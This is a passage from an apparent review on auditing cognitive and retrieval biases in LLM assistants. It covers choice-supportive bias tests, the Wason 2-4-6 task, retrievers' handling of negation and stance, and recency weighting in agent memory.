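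Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, gave this test to 17 models. The feature lists were still in the context window when the models had to "recall" them, so a model could copy the answer. Most models still made more mistakes about good features of the rejected option than of the chosen one. The GPT models differed in that they tended to attribute bad features to their chosen option as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. But a model that reads its context accurately will pass this test however much it favours its own choices, and Zhuang and colleagues expected models to get better at this.

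They therefore designed a test that requires no recall. One model chooses between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. Another model is told the decision and explains what the neutral traits suggest about each candidate. GPT-4o then rates each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). They ran the test 50 times on each of 19 models. Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably.

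Changing "chosen" to "chosen by you" in the prompt's description of a candidate widened the gap between the two ratings from 3.9 to 5.8. The gap was about 4.3 for 284 university-educated people and smaller for many of the models.

The new test measures favouritism but no longer measures memory. A model that has just learned who got the job may also mistake a request to explain the candidates' traits for a request to explain the decision. The original test may be worth using again for a system with a memory store. The supplier assistant, for example, could choose between two valve makers, write a few notes, and lose the original details when the conversation ends. If the notes favour the maker it chose, its later recollections will too.

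### Three broad batteries

Several groups have used recipes like this to test many biases at once. For *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), psychologists helped write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. Software filled in the details of each scenario in 25 ways and wrote prompts at five levels of detail. The team collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

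These percentages are hard to interpret because the battery counts biased answers without comparing them with answers to an unbiased version of the same question. One question asks whether strangers laughing as you enter a room is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed at random would score 67 per cent. The 57.3 per cent for a very small model may mostly reflect confusion.

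The models did well on confirmation bias, avoiding the biased answer about 88 per cent of the time, but the standard for what counts as biased is debatable. In one illustration, you have a fever, a sore throat and fatigue, and you think it's probably flu. A doctor says it might be strep but it's too early to tell. Asking for flu medicine then counts as confirmation bias, although such a weak hint need not overturn a reasonable first guess.

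*CogBias* compares every item with a version that lacks the trigger for the bias. It covers three models and four families of bias, mostly using existing datasets. On items from Malberg and colleagues' collection, which include anchoring, the triggers shifted answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. In 30 to 66 per cent of comparisons between two texts, the models' choice depended on which text came first. The study defines confirmation bias but does not test for it.

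Weerasekara and colleagues asked whether a user's own bias spreads to the model. They tested nine biases in eight models, using 24,300 messages in which a user showed some bias. Each model answered with no earlier message from the user, with a neutral one, and with a biased one. The neutral message turned out to be essential. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. The total change therefore splits into two parts:

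$$\underbrace{0.401-0.350}_{+0.051}=\underbrace{(0.436-0.350)}_{+0.086}+\underbrace{(0.401-0.436)}_{-0.035}$$

Any message at all increased the score, and the biased content itself reduced it slightly. Without the neutral condition, the user's bias would have seemed to make the model more biased. The effects were reversed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a neutral message lowered the score by 0.101 and biased content raised it by 0.037. Users did not pass on their particular bias either. For example, an anchored user had no special tendency to make the model anchor.

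The score itself needs care. It comes from Malberg and colleagues, and in its simplest form it is

$$m=\frac{|a_1-y|-|a_2-y|}{\max(|a_1-y|,\,|a_2-y|)}$$

where $a_1$ is the control answer, $a_2$ the treatment answer and $y$ a reference value. Suppose $y$ is the anchor, 87. A model that moves from 50 to 70 scores 0.54, while one that moves from 80 to 90 scores 0.57, although it moved half as far. Weerasekara and colleagues also ignore the sign of the score when they average it, so a shift away from the anchor counts as much as one towards it. A model that merely became more erratic after a user's message would appear more biased.

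### The same score from a different cause

The main objection to this approach is that a human label may not fit what the machine is doing. Sühr and colleagues compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died.

Their technical version of the objection uses a condition called measurement invariance. Let $X$ be the test score, $\xi$ the trait it is supposed to measure and $g$ a group of test-takers. The test measures the same thing in every group only if

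$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In other words, once you know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group should tell you nothing more about their score. Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality tests, where some models choose the same option for every question. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 2, giving an average of 3, which looks like a normal human personality.

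Bias tests have similar problems. A memorised answer can produce a perfect score, as it did on the classic puzzles. Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. In Knipper and colleagues' battery, more detailed prompts raised the models' resistance to availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) from 72 to 87 per cent. But restating the task with some context lowered their resistance to overattribution (blaming people's behaviour on their character) from 67 to 59 per cent.

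Deference to the user is a third possible cause, and studies can label it as several different human biases. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026) added a wrong answer, X, to 937 yes-or-no questions in three ways. The user says that they think the answer is X ("acquiescence"), that they have just read X in the news ("availability bias"), or that everyone else has said X ("bandwagon effect"). All three made the five models less accurate, and the user's own opinion had the largest effect. But availability bias in people depends on how easily an example comes to mind, and here the user supplies the answer.

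When a model appears to defer to a user, it may partly be responding to how convincing the argument is. Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to their puzzles. A bare wrong answer reduced accuracy by 11 per cent, a wrong answer with a deliberately faulty argument by 7 per cent, and a mistaken solution written by another model by 34 per cent. The user endorsed the wrong answer each time, so the much larger drop in the last case suggests that deference was not the only cause.

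Even for people, Berthet's review found no reliable measure of confirmation bias based on behaviour rather than self-report. Berthet then tried a measure in which people test a hypothesis about someone they will interview, for example that the person is an extrovert. They choose eight questions from a list of twenty. Eight of the listed questions assume the trait, eight assume its opposite and four are neutral. The score is the percentage of chosen questions that assume the trait.

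With four such problems, the test reached a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68. This statistic measures how well the items in a test agree with each other, and the usual minimum is 0.70. The reported effect size of 3.64 is the average score, 51.67, divided by the spread of scores, 14.21. It is very large because it takes zero as the unbiased score. Choosing questions at random would give 40 per cent, and measured from there, the effect is about 0.8. Berthet also intended to measure how people weigh evidence, but the task measures which evidence they look for.

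Berthet and de Gardelle's *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023), a later review of 108 studies, is more encouraging about bias tests in general. Reliability was usually above 0.70 when researchers reported it, but they often didn't, and many biases had only single-item tests, which give no way to check reliability. Berthet's 2021 study found that people's scores on different biases barely correlated. Human psychology therefore gives little support for combining a model's scores on eight biases into one overall score.

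### When an auditor needs to know the cause

One reply is that an audit only has to detect a bias, not explain it. If the assistant consistently raises its estimate of on-time deliveries after a colleague guesses 90 per cent, the firm will overrate its suppliers whatever the reason. *CogBias* takes this position, using "cognitive bias" for behaviour that resembles a human bias without claiming that the same process causes it.

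The reply is right for the situation that the auditor tested. A reliable, harmful pattern is enough reason to reject an assistant or prefer another version of it. But the firm will also use the assistant in situations that nobody tested, and there the cause matters. If the assistant defers to its user, it may ignore the same 90 per cent in an old delivery report. If any prominent number shifts its estimate, the number in the report will shift it too. If it has memorised what textbooks say about anchoring, it might be unaffected by an obvious "more or less than 90 per cent?" but still follow the number in the report. The auditor can separate these explanations by presenting the same number as the user's guess, as a line in a document and as the output of a random-number generator.

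A test score can also fail to predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and reported that the models' scores did not track their behaviour on related practical tasks.

The right fix also depends on the cause. If the assistant is deferring to the manager, hiding the manager's guess until the assistant has answered should help, but this won't help with a misleading number in a document. In *CogBias*, a prompt telling models to avoid bias made their choices much less dependent on the order of the options, but it reduced accuracy on judgment problems such as anchoring by 4.4 per cent.

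A remedy may work for a different reason than its designers had in mind. *CogBias* also reduced biased answers by altering the models' internal activity along a direction associated with the bias, but altering it along random directions worked almost as well, with about 1.6 per cent less reduction. For one model, the changes that reduced judgment biases lowered performance on other tasks by 19 percentage points.

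Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues added a warning about bias after the user's misleading remark. Accuracy recovered, and two models did better than they had without the misleading remark. But every question had only two answers, and the suggested one was always wrong, so a model could get full marks by rejecting whatever the user suggested. A fair test would include correct suggestions too, because a manager who has dealt with the valve maker for years will often be right.

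## Does the system look for and find evidence on both sides?

If the assistant reads only good news about the valve maker, it may have searched only for good news, or it may have searched for problems and the retriever returned good news anyway. Better instructions might fix one-sided queries, but they would not fix a retriever that returns good news regardless of the query. An auditor therefore needs to test the queries and the retrieval separately.

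### Three numbers and a hidden rule

The best-known test of how people look for evidence is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them not to announce a rule until they felt highly confident.

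Suppose a student guesses that the numbers go up by two. The student tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24 and 1, 3, 5, hears that each set fits, and announces the rule. It is wrong, because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the student would have heard "yes" every time. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have revealed the mistake, because it breaks the student's rule but fits Wason's.

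Only a set that breaks the guess but fits the true rule can eliminate a guess of this kind. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both the student's rule and Wason's, so the student gets the "no" they expected.

Six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced any. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's written reasons by the number that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. On average, the six also tried eight sets before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four, so patience may partly explain the six students' success. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the sets they tried next still fitted it.

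### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

The students' strategy failed because the true rule was much broader than the obvious guess. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is really a positive test strategy, a tendency to test cases that people expect to have the property of interest. People can do this without wanting to be proved right, and it can be a good way to discover that they are wrong.

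Let $H$ be the cases that the guess picks out and $T$ the cases that really have the property. A positive test takes a case from $H$ and refutes the guess if the case turns out not to be in $T$. A negative test takes a case from outside $H$ and refutes the guess if the case turns out to be in $T$. The chances of a refutation are

$$\text{positive test: } P(\lnot T\mid H)\qquad\qquad \text{negative test: } P(T\mid \lnot H)$$

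In Wason's puzzle, the true rule is "in increasing order", so a positive test can't refute the guess "up by two". If the rule and the guess were swapped, a negative test couldn't refute the guess, but a positive test such as 1, 5, 9 would.

Many properties worth investigating are rare, which favours positive tests. Suppose a firm has 1,000 valves, 20 of them leak, and an engineer suspects that the leaking valves are exactly the 25 in batch 7. Only 10 of those 25 leak. A valve picked at random from batch 7 has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound valve there would refute the guess. A valve picked at random from the other 975 has about a 1 per cent chance of leaking, which would also refute it. An engineer with time for only a few tests should start with batch 7.

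Even in Wason's puzzle, a student can eliminate a wrong guess without trying to refute anything. Someone who suspects both "up by two" and "equal steps" might try 5, 10, 15 hoping to confirm the second, and would also eliminate the first.

### Language models play the game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned the puzzle into a game for language models. Each game starts with three whole numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 79, 43, 31 are all prime, never increase, are all positive, and include at least one prime. The model states a guess, proposes a new set, learns whether the set fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. Software turns each guess into a short program that checks whether the model's next set fits its own guess. The measure is Wason's ratio, totalled over all games up to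 the first correct guess:

$$\text{I:C}=\frac{\text{number of sets that break the model's current guess}}{\text{number of sets that fit it}}$$

Eleven models played 80 games each, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio of sets that broke a model's guess to sets that fitted it ran from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model proposed more sets that fitted. At 0.14, about one set in eight broke the guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

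A ratio of 1 is not a standard of correct behaviour, though, for the reason Klayman and Ha give. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, though some are not. Suppose the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "at least one prime". No set that breaks this guess can refute it, since a set without primes also fails the hidden rule. The set 4, 6, 7 does refute it, because it fits the guess but fails the hidden rule. The model therefore does better in this game by testing sets that fit its guess, which gives it a low ratio.

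The ratio also does not explain one of the largest differences in the results. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The reasoning evidently helped in some way other than making the model try harder to refute itself.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the player is told to reverse one property of the last set, for example by following rising numbers with falling ones. In Dual-Goal, the player is asked to find two rules at once, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The player gets "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of "yes" or "no", so neither answer sounds like a failure.

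Average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent across the six models that reasoned before answering. For the other five, the published figures average 19 per cent without help, 25 per cent with Think-in-Opposites and 13 per cent with Dual-Goal, so a prompt that helps one kind of model can harm another.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reduced confirmation bias. The smallest Qwen3 model wrote far more reasoning per turn under both remedies, which might have helped regardless of what it tested. With Think-in-Opposites, the model QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50 to 59 per cent, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. That gain is about seven games out of 80, so it may be luck, but the ratio changed too little to explain it.

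Models can also learn the habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on sets that the same models had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Both models then did better even without the prompt, and also improved at a different puzzle, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics, solving 60 per cent of a set of competition problems with up to five retries after a wrong answer, compared with 33 per cent before training. The larger model's improvement in mathematics was small enough to be due to chance.

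### From sets of numbers to search queries

An auditor can test the supplier assistant for the same habit by giving it the working claim that the valve maker is reliable in half the runs and unreliable in the other half, with the same store throughout. The auditor logs every query, and someone who doesn't know which claim the assistant was given sorts the queries by whether they seek good news, bad news or neither. If the assistant looks for good news under the first claim and bad news under the second, it is using a positive test strategy. Xiao and Yu used much the same method to log the queries of search agents that started from a wrong hypothesis.

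In Wason's puzzle, a set of numbers gets only a "yes" or a "no", but a query for punctual deliveries may return several notes, including some about late ones. How much harm a one-sided query does therefore depends on the retriever.

### Matched queries

To test the retriever, the auditor fills a store with equal numbers of notes for and against a claim, such as that a supplier is reliable. It helps to write the notes in pairs, like "The May order arrived two days early" and "The June order arrived two days late", so that neither side has longer notes or shares more words with the query. The auditor then sends two matched queries, one for evidence that the supplier is reliable and one for evidence that it is unreliable, and compares the results.

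Suppose the store has six favourable notes, F1 to F6, and six unfavourable ones, U1 to U6, and the retriever returns four notes per query:

- "reliable": F2, F5, U1, F3
- "unreliable": F2, U1, F5, U4

The share of favourable notes is 0.75 for the "reliable" list and 0.50 for the "unreliable" list. The overlap, which is the number of notes in both lists divided by the number in either, is 3/5, or 0.6. The first unfavourable note is third in the "reliable" list and second in the "unreliable" list. This rank matters when the model reads only the top of the list. If this assistant read two notes per search, it would see no unfavourable evidence from the "reliable" query.

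Two simple combinations of the shares separate two different properties of a retriever. If $s_+$ is the favourable share for the "reliable" query and $s_-$ the favourable share for the "unreliable" one, then

$$\text{response}=s_+-s_-\qquad\qquad\text{lean}=\frac{s_++s_-}{2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

The response is how much the results change when the request changes, and the lean is how much they favour one side across both requests combined.

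| Retriever | Favourable share, "reliable" | Favourable share, "unreliable" | Response | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the side requested | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ignores which side is requested | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns good news regardless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The example above | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The first two retrievers behave in opposite ways, but neither favours the supplier. The third would return identical lists for the two queries, and the second might too, which is one reason identical lists alone are weak evidence.

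One pair of queries is weak evidence, because a retriever that drew four of the twelve notes at random would return an uneven split 55 per cent of the time. The auditor needs to test many claims and many stores, and the claims should vary in form. If good news about the supplier always supported the claim, the auditor could not tell whether the retriever was selecting for positive wording or for supporting evidence. Good news counts against a claim such as "The supplier often misses deadlines", so including such claims separates the two explanations.

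The opposing query needs to be worded with the same care, because English has many ways to deny something. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several, including a separate word ("not reliable"), a prefix ("unreliable"), a word with a negative meaning ("fails to deliver") and a pair of opposites ("punctual" and "late"). A lexical retriever treats "reliable" and "unreliable" as unrelated words. But the query "not reliable" matches any note that calls the supplier reliable, and many search tools discard "not" because it is common. An audit that used only one form of negation might therefore measure only how the retriever handles that form.

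### Why "not" may barely register

Dense retrievers don't depend on exact words, but their training gives them a similar problem. In a common method, the retriever receives a query, a text that answers it and a batch of texts that answer other queries. It learns to place the query's embedding closest to that of the right text. Since most of the other texts are about other subjects, recognising the subject is usually enough to pick the right one. As Petcu and colleagues explain, this training pushes texts with different content apart, but a statement and its negation have nearly the same content.

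A toy embedding with just two numbers, one for the subject and one for the side taken, shows what happens. Let the "reliable" query and the favourable notes be $(1,\,0.1)$ and the unfavourable notes $(1,\,-0.1)$. The query's cosine similarity is 1 with a favourable note and

$$\frac{1\times1+0.1\times(-0.1)}{1^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.99}{1.01}\approx0.98$$

with an unfavourable one. The side does make a difference, but a slightly longer note or an unusual phrase could easily outweigh a gap of 0.02.

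The NevIR benchmark measures how often retrievers have this problem. Each item has two texts that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", and two queries, one for each text. The retriever passes an item only if it ranks the right text first for both queries. Random ranking would get each query right half the time, so it would pass a quarter of the items. A retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same text first both times, so it gets one query wrong and fails the item. A score well below 25 per cent therefore shows that a retriever keeps choosing the same text for both queries rather than guessing.

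van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original experiments and added newer systems. TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25, passed 2 per cent of the items. They tested sixteen dense retrievers that compress each text into a single embedding, and fifteen scored below chance, between 6.5 and 22.6 per cent. The exception, GritLM, reached 39 per cent.

Rerankers did better. They read the query and the text together, and reorder a list that a faster retriever has produced. The best conventional reranker scored 65 per cent, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a general language model instructed to rank the texts, scored 77 per cent. People score 100 per cent. A good reranker can therefore correct many of the retriever's mistakes, but only if the retriever's list includes the opposing notes.

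Training on NevIR's examples raised a typical dense retriever's score to about 50 per cent. But in van den Elsen and colleagues' experiment, the version with the best negation score became very poor at ordinary web searches. A compromise version scored about one point lower on NevIR but did more than three times as well on the web searches. Training on NevIR also didn't help most kinds of system with queries that exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips.

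In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of contrasting texts called CoverageBench-Negate. They started with documents that supported known claims and had a language model rewrite only the supporting passage so that it supported the opposite. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. This produced 63,372 pairs. They then compared the scores three retrievers gave to the original and edited documents.

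When the edit changed less than 2 per cent of the text, BM25 scored the original higher than the edited version in 84 per cent of pairs. The dense retrievers did so less often, Qwen3 in 58 per cent and Jina in 56 per cent. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions much better, and that the dense retrievers perform close to chance.

These figures need a different reading in an audit for confirmation bias, because the queries were the collection's original topics and took neither side. BM25 can't understand a claim, so it probably ranked the originals higher because the edits removed words that the documents shared with the query or made the documents slightly longer, both of which lower a BM25 score. With neutral queries, an auditor would hope for a preference near 50 per cent, and 84 per cent is a strong lean towards the original wording. The result shows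 that a small change in wording can alter which side a lexical retriever ranks higher, but not how any of the three would respond to matched queries.

The pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that 88 per cent of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, but the other put the figure at 58 per cent. Some of the near ties may come from documents that still support both sides.

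### The same documents, a different slant

Even if both queries return the same notes, the slant of the question may affect how the model reads them. *FramingQA* (2026) gives an example in which a model classifying a legal query answers "yes" both when asked whether the query is about courts and when asked whether it is correct that the query is not about courts.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, studied this effect with the documents held fixed. They gave eight language models summaries of clinical trials and asked 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer said that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect. Ideally, the two answers in a pair would agree, since both were based on the same trials.

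As a baseline, Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice, and the two answers agreed only 76.2 per cent of the time. When the questions had opposite slants, agreement fell to 72.0 per cent. So about 24 pairs in a hundred disagreed without any change of slant, and changing it added roughly four more. The baseline is the most useful part of the design because, without it, a reader might have attributed all 28 disagreements to the slant. Answers to oppositely slanted questions had nearly as many cited trials in common as answers to the repeated question, which suggests that the slant affected the conclusions more than the choice of evidence.

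The gap was larger in multi-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4 to 70.7 per cent. But the users in these conversations also mentioned a friend's experience and many online testimonials, so the evidence differed slightly as well as the slant of the question.

The baseline is also incomplete because it repeats the positive question but not the negative one. If negative questions produce more erratic answers, agreement would fall even if the system did not favour the user's view. Asking the negative question twice would settle this, and recording the direction of each change would show whether the answers followed the question's slant.

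Accurate evidence can reduce the effect of a question's slant on the answer. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, asked health questions that leaned towards the correct answer, away from it or neither way. On 27 questions about general health, GPT-4.1 without any documents was right 92.5 per cent of the time when the question leaned towards the correct answer and 66.7 per cent when it leaned away. With one accurate document, the figures were 97.4 and 93.0 per cent.

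### Retrievers that take sides on request

Some researchers want retrievers to respond more strongly to the side requested, so that a system can deliberately look for counter-evidence. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested this with instructions such as "Find arguments supporting" followed by a claim. They counted a stance error when a retrieved argument was about the right claim but on the wrong side. The best of their three dense retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had a stance error of 39.7 per cent. That is only a little better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from a retriever unaffected by the instruction, if every claim had equally many arguments on each side.

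Training the retriever on pairs of opposing arguments about the same claim reduced the error to 2 per cent. But on a separate set of arguments, the share of results that took the right side about the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent, a problem Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. In the supplier example, a search for complaints about the valve maker might return complaints about the firm that cleans the offices. To fix this, they varied the training examples so that some wrong answers differed in topic and others in side, and added arguments rewritten to take the opposite view. This helped the more capable retrievers.

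Adding a general-purpose reranker didn't help here, despite the good results on NevIR. It lowered the untrained retriever's error only from 39.7 to 38.5 per cent, and it raised the trained retriever's error from 2 to 35.3 per cent because it reordered the results by its own relevance scores. An auditor should therefore run the matched queries on the complete search system, not only on the retriever.

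Another approach is to search separately for each side. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to find medical papers that support a sentence and papers that contradict it. Each method's score on a practice collection was the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct result, so a perfect method scores 1. A complex dense method scored 0.023 on contradictions. A system based on BM25 scored 0.75 on contradictions and 0.81 on support, and came second in the competition for finding contradictions.

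Sahoo and colleagues' system searches for support and contradictions differently because contradictions are rarer and harder to recognise. It examines the top 100 papers for support and 1,000 for contradictions. When looking for contradictions, it keeps only sentences with negating phrases such as "no evidence of", then uses a small language model to pick out the real contradictions. The phrase filter would miss contradictions that contain no negation, such as "The March order arrived nine days late" when the claim is that the supplier is punctual.

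A retriever that obeys the request makes the choice of queries more important. If the assistant sends a fraction $p$ of its queries in search of good news and the rest in search of bad news, the favourable share of everything it retrieves is

$$p\,s_++(1-p)\,s_-$$

Suppose nine in ten queries look for good news. If the retriever returns only the side requested, 90 per cent of the results are favourable. If it ignores the side, the figure is 50 per cent, and with the retriever in the worked example it is 72.5 per cent. A retriever that is barely sensitive to "not" therefore makes the results less one-sided than the queries, but it also prevents the assistant from finding counter-evidence when it tries to. Replacing that retriever with a stance-aware one could make the answers more one-sided unless the assistant also learns to ask for both sides.

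### When the store is lopsided

These calculations assume equal numbers of notes on each side, but a real store might hold nine favourable notes and three unfavourable ones. A retriever that picked four of these notes without regard to side would return three favourable notes and one unfavourable one on average, and about a quarter of the time it would return four favourable notes.

Matched queries give a misleading result with such a store. Suppose a retriever follows every request perfectly. The "reliable" query returns four favourable notes. The "unreliable" query returns all three unfavourable notes, plus a favourable one to fill the fourth place. The favourable shares are 1.00 and 0.25, which gives a lean of 0.125. The retriever in the worked example had the same lean in a balanced store, but there the retriever itself caused it.

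To separate the two causes, the auditor can divide what the retriever returned by what was available. Let $N_F$ and $N_U$ be the numbers of favourable and unfavourable notes in the store, $n_F$ and $n_U$ the numbers returned, and $r_F=n_F/N_F$ and $r_U=n_U/N_U$ the fractions of each side that the retriever found. Then

$$\frac{n_F}{n_U}=\frac{N_F}{N_U}\times\frac{r_F}{r_U}$$

The first factor on the right describes the store, and the second describes the retriever. Suppose the store holds nine favourable notes and three unfavourable ones, and a neutral query returns three favourable and one unfavourable. Both fractions are one third, so the retriever's factor is 1 and the whole imbalance comes from the store.

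The imbalance can greatly affect the final answer. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten passages at a time on the same general health questions. With eight accurate passages and two misleading ones, its answers were usually all correct when the user's question was neutral or leaned towards the truth. With two accurate passages and eight misleading ones of the most deceptive kind, only about 4 per cent were correct, even though the question leaned towards the truth. A language model wrote those misleading passages to deceive, so ordinary notes would probably have a smaller effect.

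A store that holds more evidence on one side may be accurate. If the valve maker has delivered nine good orders and three bad ones, nine favourable notes and three unfavourable ones are a correct record. But an assistant that recorded praise more readily than complaints could produce the same counts. The search results can't show which happened, so the auditor has to compare the store with the original delivery records.

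## Does memory favour what was stored last?

A memory system that favours recent notes can also give the assistant a one-sided selection. If the valve maker was often late in spring but punctual in autumn, an assistant that retrieves mostly autumn notes will call it reliable, even if the spring notes are equally good evidence.

A stored note can count as recent because it has a recent date, because the system used it recently, or because it comes late in the prompt, where the model reads it just before answering. A note dated months ago that the assistant looked up this morning and now puts at the top of the prompt is old by date, recent by use and early by position. An auditor who varies only one of these may miss a bias that depends on another.

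### How a newer note can beat a better one

Some systems are designed to favour recent notes. An influential example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues created a simulated town whose characters store their experiences as short notes, which are scored for retrieval partly by how recent they are. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of memory systems, reports that most retrieval-based systems still use this scoring scheme.

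The scheme gives each note three measures. Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours of game time since the system last retrieved the note, so it falls to 0.43 after a week and 0.027 after 30 days. Importance is a language model's rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the note and the query. The software rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weights:

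$$\text{score}=\text{recency}+\text{importance}+\text{relevance}$$

Suppose the manager asks whether the valve supplier is reliable, and two of the notes are "The March order arrived nine days late" and "The supplier's sales manager rang to confirm Friday's visit". The first is the least recently used note in the store, and the second is the most recently used. Across the whole store, importance ratings run from 2 to 10 and similarities to the query from 0.20 to 0.80.

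| | Late March order | Sales manager's call |
|---|---|---|
| Last used | 30 days ago | 1 hour ago |
| Recency, rescaled | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Importance | 6, rescaled to 0.50 | 4, rescaled to 0.25 |
| Similarity to the query | 0.80, rescaled to 1.00 | 0.44, rescaled to 0.40 |
| Score | 1.50 | 1.65 |

The phone call scores higher, although the late order is the most relevant note in the store and the more important of the two. If someone had asked about late orders an hour ago, the March note would have scored 2.50.

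The rescaling can greatly exaggerate small differences in recency. If the system had used every note within the last two hours, the raw recency values would all lie between 0.990 and 1, but the software would still stretch them to a range of 0 to 1. An hour or two would then count as much as the whole difference between the least and most relevant notes. Loading all the test notes on the same morning therefore doesn't remove the effect of recency.

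Scores based on use also reinforce themselves, because retrieving a note makes it recent again. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) describes a system in which this effect is especially strong. Each fact has a weight that starts at 1 and decays with every turn. Retrieving the fact resets the weight to 1 and slows its future decay. An ordinary fact that is never retrieved moves from working memory to an archive after 46 turns, but one that has been retrieved ten times lasts 206.

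An audit can therefore change the store even if the assistant writes no new notes. Edogun and colleagues prevented this in their test of 1,985 questions by opening the store in a read-only mode that discarded the updates. They also found that using the decay weight to rank facts reduced "answer reachability" by 5.3 percentage points, so they used it only to decide which facts stay in working memory.

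Other systems combine different kinds of recency. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) scores the time since a memory was created and the time since it was last recalled, then takes a weighted average. Changing only the creation dates in such a system would reveal only part of its preference for recent memories.

### Why recent memories can be worth more

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual engineering case for memory decay: users' preferences change, old items clutter the results, and when old and new information conflict, favouring recent items "naturally prefers current truth". It recommends fast decay for customer service and slow decay for law and medicine.

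Anderson and Schooler argue in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) that forgetting is an adaptation to what people are likely to need. They examined words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three, the chance that an item would come up again depended on how recently and how often it had come up before. These relationships had the same form as those for human memory.

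Their account treats retrieval as a decision. Let $p$ be the probability that a memory is needed now, $G$ the gain from retrieving it if it is needed, and $C$ the cost of considering it. A good system considers memories in order of $p$ and stops when

$$C>pG$$

Notes take up space in an AI system's prompt, so if there is room for only four, it makes sense to leave out those that are unlikely to help.

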